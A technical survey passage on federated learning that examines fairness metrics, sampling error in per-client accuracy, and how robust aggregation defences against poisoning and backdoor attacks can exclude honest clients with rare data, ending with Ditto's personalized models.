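Much of the literature still defines fairness between clients only as low spread in performance. *FeDABoost* (2025) calls one model fairer than another if its performance has lower variance across clients, and *FedTilt* (Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang, 2025) requires only that clients' results be closer together.

The definition goes back to *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019), which also requires the average accuracy to stay about the same. The paper's method raises each client's loss to the power $q+1$ before averaging, which gives clients with higher losses more influence on training. On a dataset of vehicle sensors, it reduced the variance in accuracy across clients from 291 to 48, mostly by improving accuracy for the weakest clients. The mean accuracy of the worst tenth of clients rose from 43.0%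 to 69.9%, while that of the best tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%. The overall average rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.7%.

Holding mean accuracy fixed prevents a method from reducing the standard deviation just by lowering the best clients' accuracy, since any loss at one client requires a gain at another. But a lower standard deviation doesn't guarantee that the weakest client gains. If half the clients have 70% accuracy and half have 90%, the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 10 points. If 99 clients in 100 have 80.2% and one has 60%, the mean is the same and the standard deviation is only 2 points, but the worst client's accuracy is 10 points lower.

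Without that condition, a model can count as fairer under the definition even if it is much less accurate. Li, Hu and colleagues tested an attack on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST in which 20% of the clients were malicious and scaled up their updates to dominate the average. TERM, a method that gives more weight to high losses, ended with a mean accuracy of 29.9% and a standard deviation of 11 points across clients. Their own method, Ditto, which adapts a model to each client, had a mean of 61.3% and a standard deviation of 13 points. By their definition, the TERM model is fairer, although it is less than half as accurate.

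They highlight the method with the highest mean minus standard deviation, which puts Ditto well ahead. But this score can also reward a loss. Changing client $k$'s accuracy by a small amount changes the score by that amount times

$$\frac1K\left(1-\frac{A_k-\bar A}{s}\right).$$

The factor is negative for any client more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the score rises when such a client does worse. In the starting list above, lowering the ten best clients from 90% to 80% raises the score from 75.5 to 76.0. *Clust-PSI-PFL* reports the mean and the standard deviation separately, as the clients' average distance from perfect accuracy and the standard deviation of that distance. If every client is at 40%, the average distance is 60 points and the standard deviation is zero.

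Training for low spread can also help an attacker. Without an attack, TERM reached 80.9% accuracy on FEMNIST and ordinary federated averaging reached 80.4%. When 20% of the clients trained on wrong labels, TERM fell to 63.6% and federated averaging only to 77.3%. Li, Hu and colleagues explain that methods favouring clients with high losses can overfit to the corrupted ones.

### What chance alone does to each measure

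So far the accuracies were exact. Measured accuracies also contain sampling error, as in the i.i.d. case. With $m_k$ independent test examples and a true accuracy of $p_k$, client $k$'s standard error is

$$\sigma_k=\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{m_k}}.$$

With 20 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, this is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/20}\approx0.089$, or about 9 points.

The lowest of many such results lies much further from the truth. Suppose that all $K$ clients have the same true accuracy and equally large test sets, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that one client's measured accuracy is $x$ or lower. Every client lies above $x$ with probability $(1-F(x))^K$, so

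$$P(A_{\min}\le x)=1-(1-F(x))^K.$$

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for every client and each client has 20 test examples. The number of correct answers per client follows a binomial distribution, so the probability $F(x)$ that a client's measured accuracy is at most $x$ is $F(0.55)=0.0100$, $F(0.50)=0.0026$ and $F(0.45)=0.0006$. Among 300 clients, the lowest measured accuracy is at most 55% with probability 95%, at most 50% with probability 54%, and at most 45% with probability 16%. It is exactly 50% or 55% about four times in five.

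The lowest accuracy also depends on the number of clients. With 20 test examples per client, its median is 65% for 10 clients and 40% for 10,000. Worst-client accuracies from federations of different sizes are therefore not comparable unless the test sets are large.

The other measures suffer too. These are typical values for 300 clients who all have a true accuracy of 80%:

| Measure | True value | 20 test examples each | 200 test examples each |
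|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 0 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Worst client | 80% | 50–55% | about 72% |
| 10th percentile | 80% | 70% | 76.5% |
| Mean of lowest tenth | 80% | 63% | 75% |
| Lowest/highest | 1 | 0.50–0.55 | about 0.8 |
| Share with at least 75% | 100% | 80% | 97% |

When each client's accuracy is measured on a small test set, the mean across clients is correct on average, but sampling error can bias other statistics, such as the share of clients below a threshold. With 20 test examples per client, a fifth of the clients can appear to fall below 75% accuracy even if the model's true accuracy is at least 75% for all of them.

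Repeating the training doesn't remove this error if every run uses the same test examples. *ORDERS* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It compares methods over five training runs on a single division of the data, so its confidence intervals describe the variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from dividing the data differently or using other clients.

### Correcting the observed spread

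Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem for groups of people, such as age groups, instead of clients. They show that common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap and the ratio between best and worst, come out too high on average. For the variance, they give the exact size of the error. A measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus a chance error that averages zero, and the variances of the two parts add up. If $V_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed variance between clients (computed with $K-1$ in the denominator) and $V_{\text{true}}$ the variance of the true accuracies, then

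$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{obs}}]=V_{\text{true}}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

The correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it:

$$\hat V=\max\left(0,\ V_{\text{obs}}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A_k(1-A_k)}{m_k-1}\right).$$

Lum and colleagues divide by $m_k$. Dividing by $m_k-1$, as we do here, removes a small remaining error, about 5% of the sampling variance when $m_k=20$. The maximum is there because a variance can't be negative.

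Suppose that 300 clients with 20 test examples each have a mean accuracy of 80% and an observed standard deviation of 12 points. The observed variance is 144 squared points. The average sampling variance is about 77, so more than half of the observed variance is due to chance. Subtracting it leaves 67, which gives a corrected standard deviation of about 8 points.

A confidence interval for the corrected variance requires a larger correction. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the test set and recalculates the variance. Resampling adds sampling error to data that already contain some, so one has to subtract roughly twice as much. Lum and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 examples each, all with a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the bootstrap intervals contained zero with no correction or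 a single one, but 99.7% did with the double correction.

The correction assumes independent test examples. If a hospital's 200 test images come from only 20 patients, its sampling error may be much larger than the formula gives, and some chance variation will remain in the corrected spread. The corrected spread also describes the federation as a whole, so it does not show which clients are badly served.

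### When to use the minimum, a percentile or intervals

The minimum client accuracy is a reasonable measure when there are few clients and each has a large test set. For a hospital with 1,000 independent test examples and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 percentage points to either side. With ten such hospitals, the best report lists all ten accuracies with their intervals, so readers can easily find the lowest.

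With many clients and small test sets, a low percentile or the mean of the lowest tenth is better than the minimum, because it stabilizes as the number of clients grows while the minimum keeps falling. However, it stabilizes at too low a value, such as 70% instead of 80% in the table above. A researcher can check for this by simulating the same test sets with the same true accuracy for every client. If the simulated 10th percentile is also 70%, an observed 70% is no evidence that the model serves any client badly.

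A percentile helps little when there are only ten clients. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (Naseer, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) calls the minimum over its ten clients noisy and also reports the 10th percentile. By the formula above, the 10th percentile of ten values is the minimum. With NumPy's default method, it lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest value to the second-lowest, so one ruined client hardly affects it.

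A claim about a particular client needs a confidence interval. A client with 10 correct answers out of 20 has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. That excludes 80%, but among 300 clients about 15 such intervals can miss the true value by chance. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, a client should count as worse than 80% only if a result as low as its own would have a probability of at most $0.05/300$ at a true accuracy of 80%. With 20 examples, this means at most 8 correct answers. A client with a true accuracy of 50% would score that low only a quarter of the time, so the test would usually miss it. With 200 examples the cutoff is about 69%, and the test would almost never miss such a client.

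Selecting clients on one half of the test data and scoring them on the other half fixes the problem with Lai and colleagues' ranking. The same method works for the worst client's accuracy, but the result is noisier because it uses fewer examples.

In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) tested UPGrad, an aggregation rule designed to avoid raising any client's loss. On a dataset of pet photographs, each of 20 clients had between 21 and 59 validation images, so one prediction changed a client's accuracy by 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points. They compared UPGrad with the weighted mean in three settings, using four measures of the differences between clients, and all 12 results favoured UPGrad. On one division of CIFAR-10, worst-client accuracy was 1.64 points higher with UPGrad (p = 0.047). But none of the 12 results remained significant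 after they corrected for all 21 tests they ran, so their data don't establish that UPGrad helps the weakest clients.

The random division of the data can matter even more. In one of Naseer and colleagues' settings, the worst client's score varied by more than 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how they divided the same texts among the clients. That is larger than most of the effects they report. In an earlier study, they used a single division and concluded that a pretrained language model widened the gap between the worst client and the rest. When they later used five divisions per setting, pretrained models helped the worst client in nine of ten comparisons. They also used a different score and equalized the amount of local training, so the single division may not be the only reason the result reversed.

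### Which clients take part in the test

A server with millions of phones can test a model on only a few of them. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects the choice of training settings such as the learning rate. They compared 16 settings at a time, picked the one that did best on a sample of clients, and then measured its error on all validation clients. Small samples raised the median error by up to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 points on three other datasets. Sampling about 100 clients gave results close to those of a full evaluation, although on CIFAR-10 that sample included every validation client.

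Differences between clients' data made small samples of clients less reliable. When Kuo and colleagues pooled the validation data and redistributed them at random among the clients, samples of the same size led to better choices on average. When every client was included, redistribution made no difference.

A biased sample did far more damage. Owners of new, fast phones may take part more often, and the model may work better for them. Kuo and colleagues simulated this by making clients more likely to take part if the model under test was more accurate on their data. On CIFAR-10 with small samples, the chosen model's error reached 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Some settings produced models that were poor overall but made no mistakes at a few clients, and the biased sample favoured those clients.

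Label skew makes such perfect scores easy to obtain. As Naseer and colleagues point out, if a client has only one class, a model that always predicts that class is right on all of the client's test data. They therefore score each client's classes on a common test set, where predicting the class for examples of other classes counts as an error. This measure is better if the client may later see other classes, but if it will see only one, its own test data more accurately show how well the model works for it.

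Kuo and colleagues studied average error and left the worst-served clients to future work. For those clients, the sample may have to be much larger. If a share $r$ of all clients is badly served, a random sample of $n$ clients includes at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If an attack has ruined the model for 5% of clients, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it has ruined the model for 1%, the same chance requires a sample of 299. If the share is 0.1%, a sample of 100 clients will miss all of them about 90% of the time. Even when the sample includes an affected client, 20 test examples may be too few to distinguish it from one whose measured accuracy is low by chance.

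## Defences that shut out unusual honest clients

A defence can stop an attack and still leave some honest clients with a bad model, because it may reject their updates along with the malicious ones. *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning* warns that this could discriminate against minorities whose data differ legitimately from most clients' data. *RAB$^2$-DEF* (2024) calls clients with skewed data "poor clients" and considers it unfair when a defence filters them out. The argument behind these warnings has four steps:

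1. The defence discards updates that lie far from the rest.
2. Honest clients with rare data send such updates.
3. The shared model therefore learns little or nothing from those clients.
4. Nobody else supplies what it would have learned from them, so it serves them worse.

A client with rare data may still send an update close to everyone else's if the current model already classifies its rare examples correctly, because training on them then barely changes the model's parameters. Rejecting a client's updates also does the client little harm when the server accepts updates from others with similar data.

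Defences differ by design in whether they discard distant updates. Khan and colleagues sort defences into those that filter, reweight or modify updates. The table shows how the argument applies to common examples.

| Defence | Effect on an unusual honest update | Where the argument can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, MultiKrum | Rejects the whole update | Clients with similar data take part in the same round |
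| Trimmed mean, median | Ignores its extreme values, one parameter at a time | The client still influences parameters where its values are ordinary |
| Clipping | Shortens it if it is too long | The update keeps its direction and some influence |
| Comparison with the server's own data | Gives it a low weight if it differs from the server's update | The server's data include similar examples |
| Comparison with the client's past updates | Removes the client if its updates are hard to predict | Rare data can produce predictable updates |
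| Noise added to the shared model | Treats it like any other update | The defence discards nothing |

The trimmed mean still uses part of an unusual client's update, but that part may do little to help the model learn the client's rare examples. The extreme values that trimming removes are probably those for the parameters that must change for the model to learn them.

### Why a robust rule ignores a lone outlier

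The definition of robustness behind the earlier guarantees makes some exclusion unavoidable. It limits how far a rule's output may lie from the mean of the honest updates, relative to the spread of those updates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) requires this limit to hold for every set of updates that could be the honest ones, because the server does not know which clients are honest.

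Suppose that ten of eleven updates are identical, the eleventh is different, and at most one client is malicious. The ten could be the honest ones, and their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return their common value. If the eleventh client is in fact honest, the rule has ignored its update completely. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all behave this way. The plain mean gives the eleventh client some influence, so it does not meet the definition of robustness. Real updates are never identical, but the closer the ten are to one another, the less influence a robust rule can give the eleventh.

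A server that samples clients has to exclude even more of them. It must decide in advance how many malicious clients to allow for per round, and Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that malicious clients can control the result of any round in which they exceed that number. Suppose 10% of the clients in a large federation are malicious and the server samples 20 per round. A round then has two malicious clients on average, but the server has to allow for eight to be 95% sure that none of 500 rounds exceeds the limit.

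A version of MultiKrum that rejects eight updates per round will then reject at least six of the 18 honest ones in an average round, even if it catches every malicious client. Because MultiKrum rejects the updates furthest from the others, the same unusual clients may be excluded repeatedly. Random rejections would do limited harm, since each client would be included in some rounds.

### Krum and the airline photographs

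The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggested that defences might exclude honest clients with diverse data. Wang and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this clearly, using the attack that makes a model classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They divided CIFAR-10 among 200 clients by a Dirichlet split, with ten clients taking part in each round. They gave photographs of Southwest planes to the attacker, who labelled them "truck", and to ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly.

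Krum never selected an update from any of these 11 clients. It selects one update per round. If its choice had not depended on the photographs, it would have selected one of the ten honest clients in about 5% of rounds, and the probability of selecting none of them in 100 rounds would have been below 1%.

MultiKrum accepted some of their updates, but only when several honest clients with Southwest photographs took part in the same round. This fits how the rule works, since each of these clients gives the others a near neighbour and so improves their scores. If the server picks ten of the 200 clients at random, however, only about 8% of rounds will include two or more of the ten clients with Southwest photographs. A group that makes up 5% of a federation can therefore look like isolated outliers.

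This experiment measured which updates Krum accepted, not how well the model worked for the clients. The Dirichlet split also makes the rejections harder to explain, because Krum may have rejected some of these clients for their unusual mix of classes. It would also make accuracies harder to compare, since clients with difficult classes do worse under any aggregation rule.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with an i.i.d. split of CIFAR-10 over 90 clients, who all took part in every round. They also gave one honest client 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Only this client and the attacker had data from a different distribution. The other clients had the same expected accuracy, so a large accuracy gap between this client and the rest had to come from the extra photographs and how the aggregation rule treated them.

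Krum stopped the backdoor because the server never selected the attacker. But Krum also rejected the client with photographs of WOW planes, and the model classified those planes poorly, so the ratio of the lowest to the highest client accuracy was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded.

The extra photographs made up about half of that client's data, since an equal share of the CIFAR-10 training images is about 556. If its test data had the same mix, a model that got all the WOW planes wrong and 80% of the other images right would be 39% accurate for this client. The ratio would be about 0.49.

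The i.i.d. split makes the cause clear, but it also makes the client with rare photographs unusually conspicuous. Such a client might stand out less in a real federation, where many clients are unusual in some way. The experiment shows that Krum can exclude an honest client and that the exclusion harms that client, but it doesn't show how many clients in a typical federation would be harmed this way.

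Excluding honest clients with unusual data doesn't guarantee protection from attackers. An attacker that deliberately kept its update close to the shared model got past the Krum defence, which made the attack stronger by ignoring honest updates. An honest client with rare data has no reason to disguise its update this way.

Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise to the shared model. This defence rejects no clients, but accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary CIFAR-10 planes or on the test set as a whole. Accuracy can therefore fall most on rare examples even when a defence does not reject distant updates.

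Li and colleagues, who developed Ditto, compared several defences by the mean and variance of honest clients' accuracies under attack. Some defences had a higher mean than plain averaging but also a higher variance, while others did not raise the mean. The higher variance would be expected if the defences rejected unusual honest clients, but without a record of the rejected updates, other causes cannot be ruled out.

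### Fair weighting can favour attackers

A natural remedy is to give badly served clients more weight in training, as TERM does. Its vulnerability to wrong labels on FEMNIST also appeared in Li and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST, where the malicious clients trained on random labels:

| Share of malicious clients | Accuracy with plain averaging | Accuracy with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
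| 20% | 89.7% | 75.1% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 75.3% | 54.7% |

With 20% malicious clients, TERM lost 15.8 points of mean accuracy over honest clients, while plain averaging lost 1.4. TERM also lost its advantage in fairness. Without an attack, the standard deviation of accuracy across clients was 7 points with TERM and 8 with plain averaging. Under attack, it rose to 12 with TERM and stayed at 8 with plain averaging.

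The weights explain why. If client $k$ has loss $F_k$, its gradient has the following weight in TERM's objective:

$$\frac{e^{tF_k}}{\sum_j e^{tF_j}}.$$

The parameter $t$ sets how strongly TERM favours high losses. Suppose that eight honest clients have a loss of 0.3 and two malicious ones have a loss of 2.3, which is about the lowest a model can reach on random labels from ten classes without memorizing them. Plain averaging gives the two malicious clients 20% of the weight. TERM gives them 65% at $t=1$, the setting in the table, and 93% at $t=2$. Li and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell further as they raised $t$.

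An honest client with unusual data could also have a loss of 2.3, and TERM would be right to give it more weight. But we can't tell from the loss alone whether the model has yet to learn the client's examples or the labels are nonsense. TERM therefore makes the opposite mistake to Krum, treating attackers as honest clients whose data the model fits poorly.

Which method does better depends on the attack. When 20% of the clients sent random updates, TERM reached 73.1% and plain averaging 90.0%. When 20% scaled up their updates to dominate the average, TERM reached 60.1% and plain averaging 55.1%. Both results are too low for either method to be a sufficient defence against that attack.

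### Counting the updates a defence accepts

Accuracy alone does not reveal whether a client is badly served because the server rejected its updates. Acceptance rates can help. For any group of clients $G$, let

$$\mathrm{AR}(G)=\frac{\text{number of updates from }G\text{ that the server accepts}}{\text{number of updates from }G\text{ that the server receives}}.$$

If $H$ is the set of honest clients and $M$ the set of malicious ones, the false-positive rate is $1-\mathrm{AR}(H)$, the share of honest updates that the server rejects. The false-negative rate is $\mathrm{AR}(M)$, the share of malicious updates that it accepts.

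The overall false-positive rate for honest clients can be low even when a defence completely excludes some of them. Suppose a server accepts 98% of the updates from 95 ordinary honest clients and none from five honest clients with rare data. It accepts 93.1% of honest updates overall, which gives a false-positive rate of only 6.9%. Evaluators should therefore also report the rate for groups they define in advance, such as clients with a rare class or a certain type of scanner.

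Krum needs a different baseline because it accepts only one update per round. With ten clients per round, the average acceptance rate is 10% even if Krum selects clients from every group at the same rate, so only differences between groups are informative. For defences that reweight updates, one can replace acceptance with a client's weight divided by the weight it would have without the defence. For the trimmed mean, one can use the share of a client's parameter values that remain after trimming.

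Khan and colleagues measured both error rates for the defence FLDetector under an attack adapted to it. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones, divides the clients into two groups by how far their updates differ from the predictions, removes the less predictable group and restarts training. The table gives the results with 20% malicious clients, and its last column is calculated from the two error rates. In FedSGD, clients send a single gradient per round, while in federated averaging (FedAvg) they train for longer before sending an update.

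| Dataset and training method | Honest clients removed | Malicious clients kept | Malicious share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 45% | 100% | 31% |
| MNIST, FedAvg | 1% | 100% | 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedSGD | 62% | 30% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg | 6% | 100% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST, both methods | 0% | 100% | 20% |

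On FEMNIST, FLDetector removed no honest clients, but only because it removed nobody. On MNIST with FedSGD, it removed almost half of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones, so the malicious share rose from 20% to 31%. In general, if $\delta$ is the malicious share before filtering, the share afterwards is

$$\frac{\delta\,\mathrm{AR}(M)}{\delta\,\mathrm{AR}(M)+(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{AR}(H)}.$$

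The malicious share of accepted clients is lower than $\delta$ only if the defence accepts malicious clients at a lower rate than honest ones. The defence did so on Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD, but it removed 62% of the honest clients and reduced the malicious share by only about 4 percentage points.

These figures don't show that FLDetector removes clients with rare data more often than other honest clients. Khan and colleagues give one false-positive rate for all honest clients, and the attack may have made ordinary honest clients look less predictable than malicious ones. Checking this would require separate rates for honest clients with common data and those with rare data.

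Even detailed acceptance rates cannot replace accuracy. The plain mean accepts every honest update, but it also accepts every malicious one, so the model may be useless. Krum rejects most honest clients in every round, but this does them little harm when their data are i.i.d. An accepted update may also have almost no effect if thousands of others pull the model in another direction. *RAB$^2$-DEF* defines fairness as participation in the model, which acceptance rates measure directly, but a client can participate in every round and still get a model that fails on its data.

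In a simulation, the researcher knows which clients are malicious. In a real hospital network, the operators can count how often the server rejects each hospital, but a high count could result from an attack, a faulty scanner or unusual patients.

### Attacks that aim at unequal performance

An attacker may want the model to serve some people worse than others. *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023) gives the example of drug companies training a shared model, where one company wants it to work well for its own drug and badly for its competitors' drugs.

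One experiment on CIFAR-10 tested an attacker who wanted the model to recognize only two of the ten classes. The attacker controlled one client among ten, the data were i.i.d., and updates were combined by plain averaging. When the attacker joined after 80 rounds of honest training, accuracy on those two classes was 91.6%, slightly below the 94.4% without an attack. Accuracy on the other eight fell from 90.2% to 0.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 91.0% to 18.9%.

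Such a collapse is easy to notice on a balanced test set. It would be less obvious if 90% of the test examples came from the two favoured classes, because overall accuracy would still be about 83%. But the model would be useless to a client that had only the other classes.

More recent attacks try to increase inequality while preserving average accuracy. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, study this problem for banks that jointly train a model to predict credit risk. They focus on group fairness, which concerns demographic groups such as men and women rather than clients. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that one client may hold data from several such groups. A model can therefore be accurate for a bank's customers as a whole while treating its female customers unfairly.

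Trivedi and colleagues measure inequality by the equal opportunity difference. Among people whose correct label is positive, it is the gap between two groups in the share that the model labels positive. Zero means no gap and 1 is the largest possible gap. In their method, Fairis, each client reports this difference, $D_k$, for its own model and data. The server then gives the client the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-D_k}{\sum_j(\eta-D_j)},\qquad \eta>1.$$

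Trivedi and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that a client's weight always falls as its reported difference rises, but never reaches zero. For example, with $\eta=1.01$ and three clients that report differences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the client that reports 0.8 gets 11% of the weight instead of one third.

The Fairis experiments used three clients, one of them malicious. On Taiwan Credit, a dataset of credit-card customers, the attacker's model could have a difference of 0.55 while its accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. A defence based on accuracy would probably miss this attack. Fairis reduced the attacker's weight from 33.3% to 19.8%. With a stronger attack that changed accuracy by 3.8 points, the weight fell to 15.2%.

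Fairis failed against weaker attacks on Adult, a dataset for predicting income. The honest clients' models were already so unequal that the attacker did not stand out, and Fairis gave it between 33.5% and 34.3% of the weight, slightly more than an equal share. Only the strongest attack reduced the attacker's weight, to 18.3%, but in that case the attacker's accuracy differed by 20 points from that of a run without an attack.

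Reducing the attacker's weight does not necessarily make the model fairer. Under the strongest attack on Taiwan Credit, Fairis cut the attacker's weight to 4.8%, yet the honest clients' equal opportunity difference stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 with every method tested. Fairis also assumes that malicious clients report their differences honestly. Trivedi and colleagues call this its most serious limitation, since an attacker could report zero. Fairis also reduces the influence of an honest bank whose data lead to an unequal model, as it does an attacker's, which raises a similar concern about excluding honest clients.

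Local scores can also miss inequality between groups altogether. Suppose the model labels every creditworthy customer of one bank as creditworthy, but none at a second bank. Each bank's male and female customers are treated the same, so the difference within each bank is zero. But if the first bank's creditworthy customers are 99 men and one woman, and the second's are one man and 99 women, the model recognizes 99% of the men and 1% of the women. The overall difference is 0.98, the same as in a computer-checked example by Trivedi and colleagues. Results for each client would reveal this problem, because the model fails completely at the second bank. Inequality within each bank would show up only in results for each group.

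### Methods that claim robustness and fairness

Several methods try to exclude attackers while keeping unusual honest clients. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Basharat, Bian and colleagues, 2025) first screens out clients whose gradients are far from the honest ones, then uses the earlier fair-training method that raises each client's loss to a power. The paper reports better robustness and fairness on real datasets.

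The screening addresses TERM's weakness, because an attacker cannot gain weight from a high loss once the server has removed it. But the fair weighting also can't help an honest client that the server has removed. The combination therefore works best when attackers are further from the centre than honest clients with rare data. An average over all honest clients would not show whether this was true of the most unusual ones.

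*FedAA* (He, Chen and Zhang, 2024) makes the trade-off adjustable. The server adds up each client's distances to all the others and keeps the M% of clients with the smallest totals. It then learns how much weight to give each of them by testing the shared model on a small dataset of its own, such as 100 images of each digit. According to the paper, a larger M risks admitting attackers, while a smaller M excludes honest clients whose data could help the model serve everyone.

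Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious. A server that keeps the 80% of updates closest to the centre will include every honest client only if all the malicious updates are further from the centre than the most unusual honest one. If ten attackers stay close to the centre, the server will keep them and reject ten honest clients in their place. He and colleagues tested FedAA against relatively simple attacks, in which malicious clients sent random noise, sent the same random value for every parameter, or reversed and rescaled their honest updates. At high intensity, such updates are easier to separate by distance than those of an attacker who imitates an honest client.

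The server's balanced dataset gives FedAA outside information that Krum lacks. With it, FedAA rewards the server for giving weight to clients with rare digits, provided they pass the distance test. But FedAA would not reward learning the WOW planes unless the server's dataset contained similar photographs. He et al. report better robustness than competing methods but only comparable fairness, which they define as a low standard deviation across clients.

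No server can always distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data, so a convincing test of these defences should include attackers that imitate unusual honest clients. It should report acceptance rates and accuracy separately for honest clients with rare data, and compare both with a run without attackers. Ditto, by Li and colleagues, instead gives each client a personalized model so that the client depends less on what the server accepts.

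## Personalized models and what their scores show

Ditto gives each client its own model, which changes what a per-client test measures. When one shared model is 95% accurate at one hospital and 80% at another, the second hospital's cases must be harder for that model, unless the gap is due to chance. With personalized models, the second hospital may have harder cases, a worse model or both. A server test set doesn't help, because there is no single model to run on it. Comparing different models on the same client's data is more informative.

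### Ditto's objective

Let $F_k$ again be the average loss on client $k$'s data, and let $w^*$ be the shared model that ordinary federated training aims for. In Ditto, client $k$ looks for the personalized model $v_k$ that minimizes

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k-w^*\|^2.$$

The first term measures how well the model fits the client's own data. The second penalizes the squared distance between the personalized and shared parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. At $\lambda=0$ the penalty disappears and the client trains alone. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the personalized model approaches the shared model $w^*$.

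In each round of Ditto, a participating client updates the shared model as usual and sends the update to the server. It then takes a few training steps on its personalized model $v_k$, which it keeps locally. Attackers can therefore affect $v_k$ only through the shared model, which Ditto does nothing to protect.

Li and colleagues work out the best $\lambda$ for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number. The client's own data give an estimate with error variance $s$, and the true numbers vary between honest clients with variance $\tau^2$. Of the $K$ clients, $K_a$ are malicious, and their numbers vary with a larger variance $\tau_a^2$. If the server uses the plain mean, the best value is

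$$\lambda^*=\frac{sK}{K\tau^2+\frac{K_a}{K-1}(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)}.$$

Suppose there are ten clients and $s=\tau^2=1$. Without attackers, $\lambda^*=1$, which puts the personalized estimate halfway between the client's own estimate and the shared one. If two of the ten are malicious with $\tau_a^2=100$, $\lambda^*$ falls to 0.31. The table gives an honest client's expected squared error.

| | Training alone | $\lambda=0.31$ | $\lambda=1$ | Shared model |
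|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Two attackers | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 2.98 |

Under attack, a client that stays at $\lambda=1$ has about a third of the shared model's error, but it would have done slightly better by training only on its own data.

### Gain over local training

The same thing can happen with real models, so a personalized model needs two baselines. Let $u_k$ be the model that client $k$ gets by training alone. The gain over local training is

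$$g_k=A_k(v_k)-A_k(u_k).$$

Li and colleagues report the accuracies needed to calculate its average over honest clients. In the attacks below, malicious clients scale up their updates to dominate the average of all updates. Each client in CelebA holds photographs of one celebrity. The Stack Overflow task is to predict the tags on users' questions.

| Dataset and malicious share | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto | Gain over shared model | Gain over local training |
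|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0% | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 55.1% | 87.4% | 90.2% | 35.1 | 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 59.8 | −0.3 |
| FEMNIST, 0% | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% | 3.0 | 20.6 |
| FEMNIST, 20% | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% | 29.9 | −0.7 |
| CelebA, 0% | 91.1% | 69.2% | 91.1% | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| Stack Overflow, 0% | 15.5% | 31.1% | 31.7% | 16.2 | 0.6 |

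(For the shared model on FEMNIST under attack, Li and colleagues give 31.4% in one table and 36.4% in others. The choice doesn't affect the last column.)

On Fashion-MNIST, Ditto's lead over the shared model grows from 3 to 60 points as the attack gets stronger, because the shared model collapses. Meanwhile, Ditto's gain over local training shrinks from 6.7 points to about zero. At that point Ditto still limits the damage from the attack, but its clients do only about as well as they would by training alone.

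A client that trains alone has a perfect defence by the usual standard, because its accuracy stays at about 87% whatever the attackers do. If robustness were the only aim, every client should train alone. A robustness score for personalized models therefore means little unless the evaluation also reports what clients gain by training together.

The two gains can also differ when nobody attacks. On CelebA, the average client gains 22 points by joining the federation, but personalization does not improve on the shared model. On Stack Overflow, personalization doubles the shared model's accuracy, but users who train alone do almost as well. Comparing Ditto only with the shared model would make Stack Overflow look like the greater success for federated learning.

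The average gain can be positive even when some clients do worse. If 80% of clients gained 5 points and 20% lost 6, the average would be 2.8 points, the same as in the second row of the table. Reporting the share of clients with a negative gain would show this, although with small test sets some gains will be negative by chance. The local baseline needs as much tuning as the federated method, or the gain will be overstated.

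### How much collaboration is best

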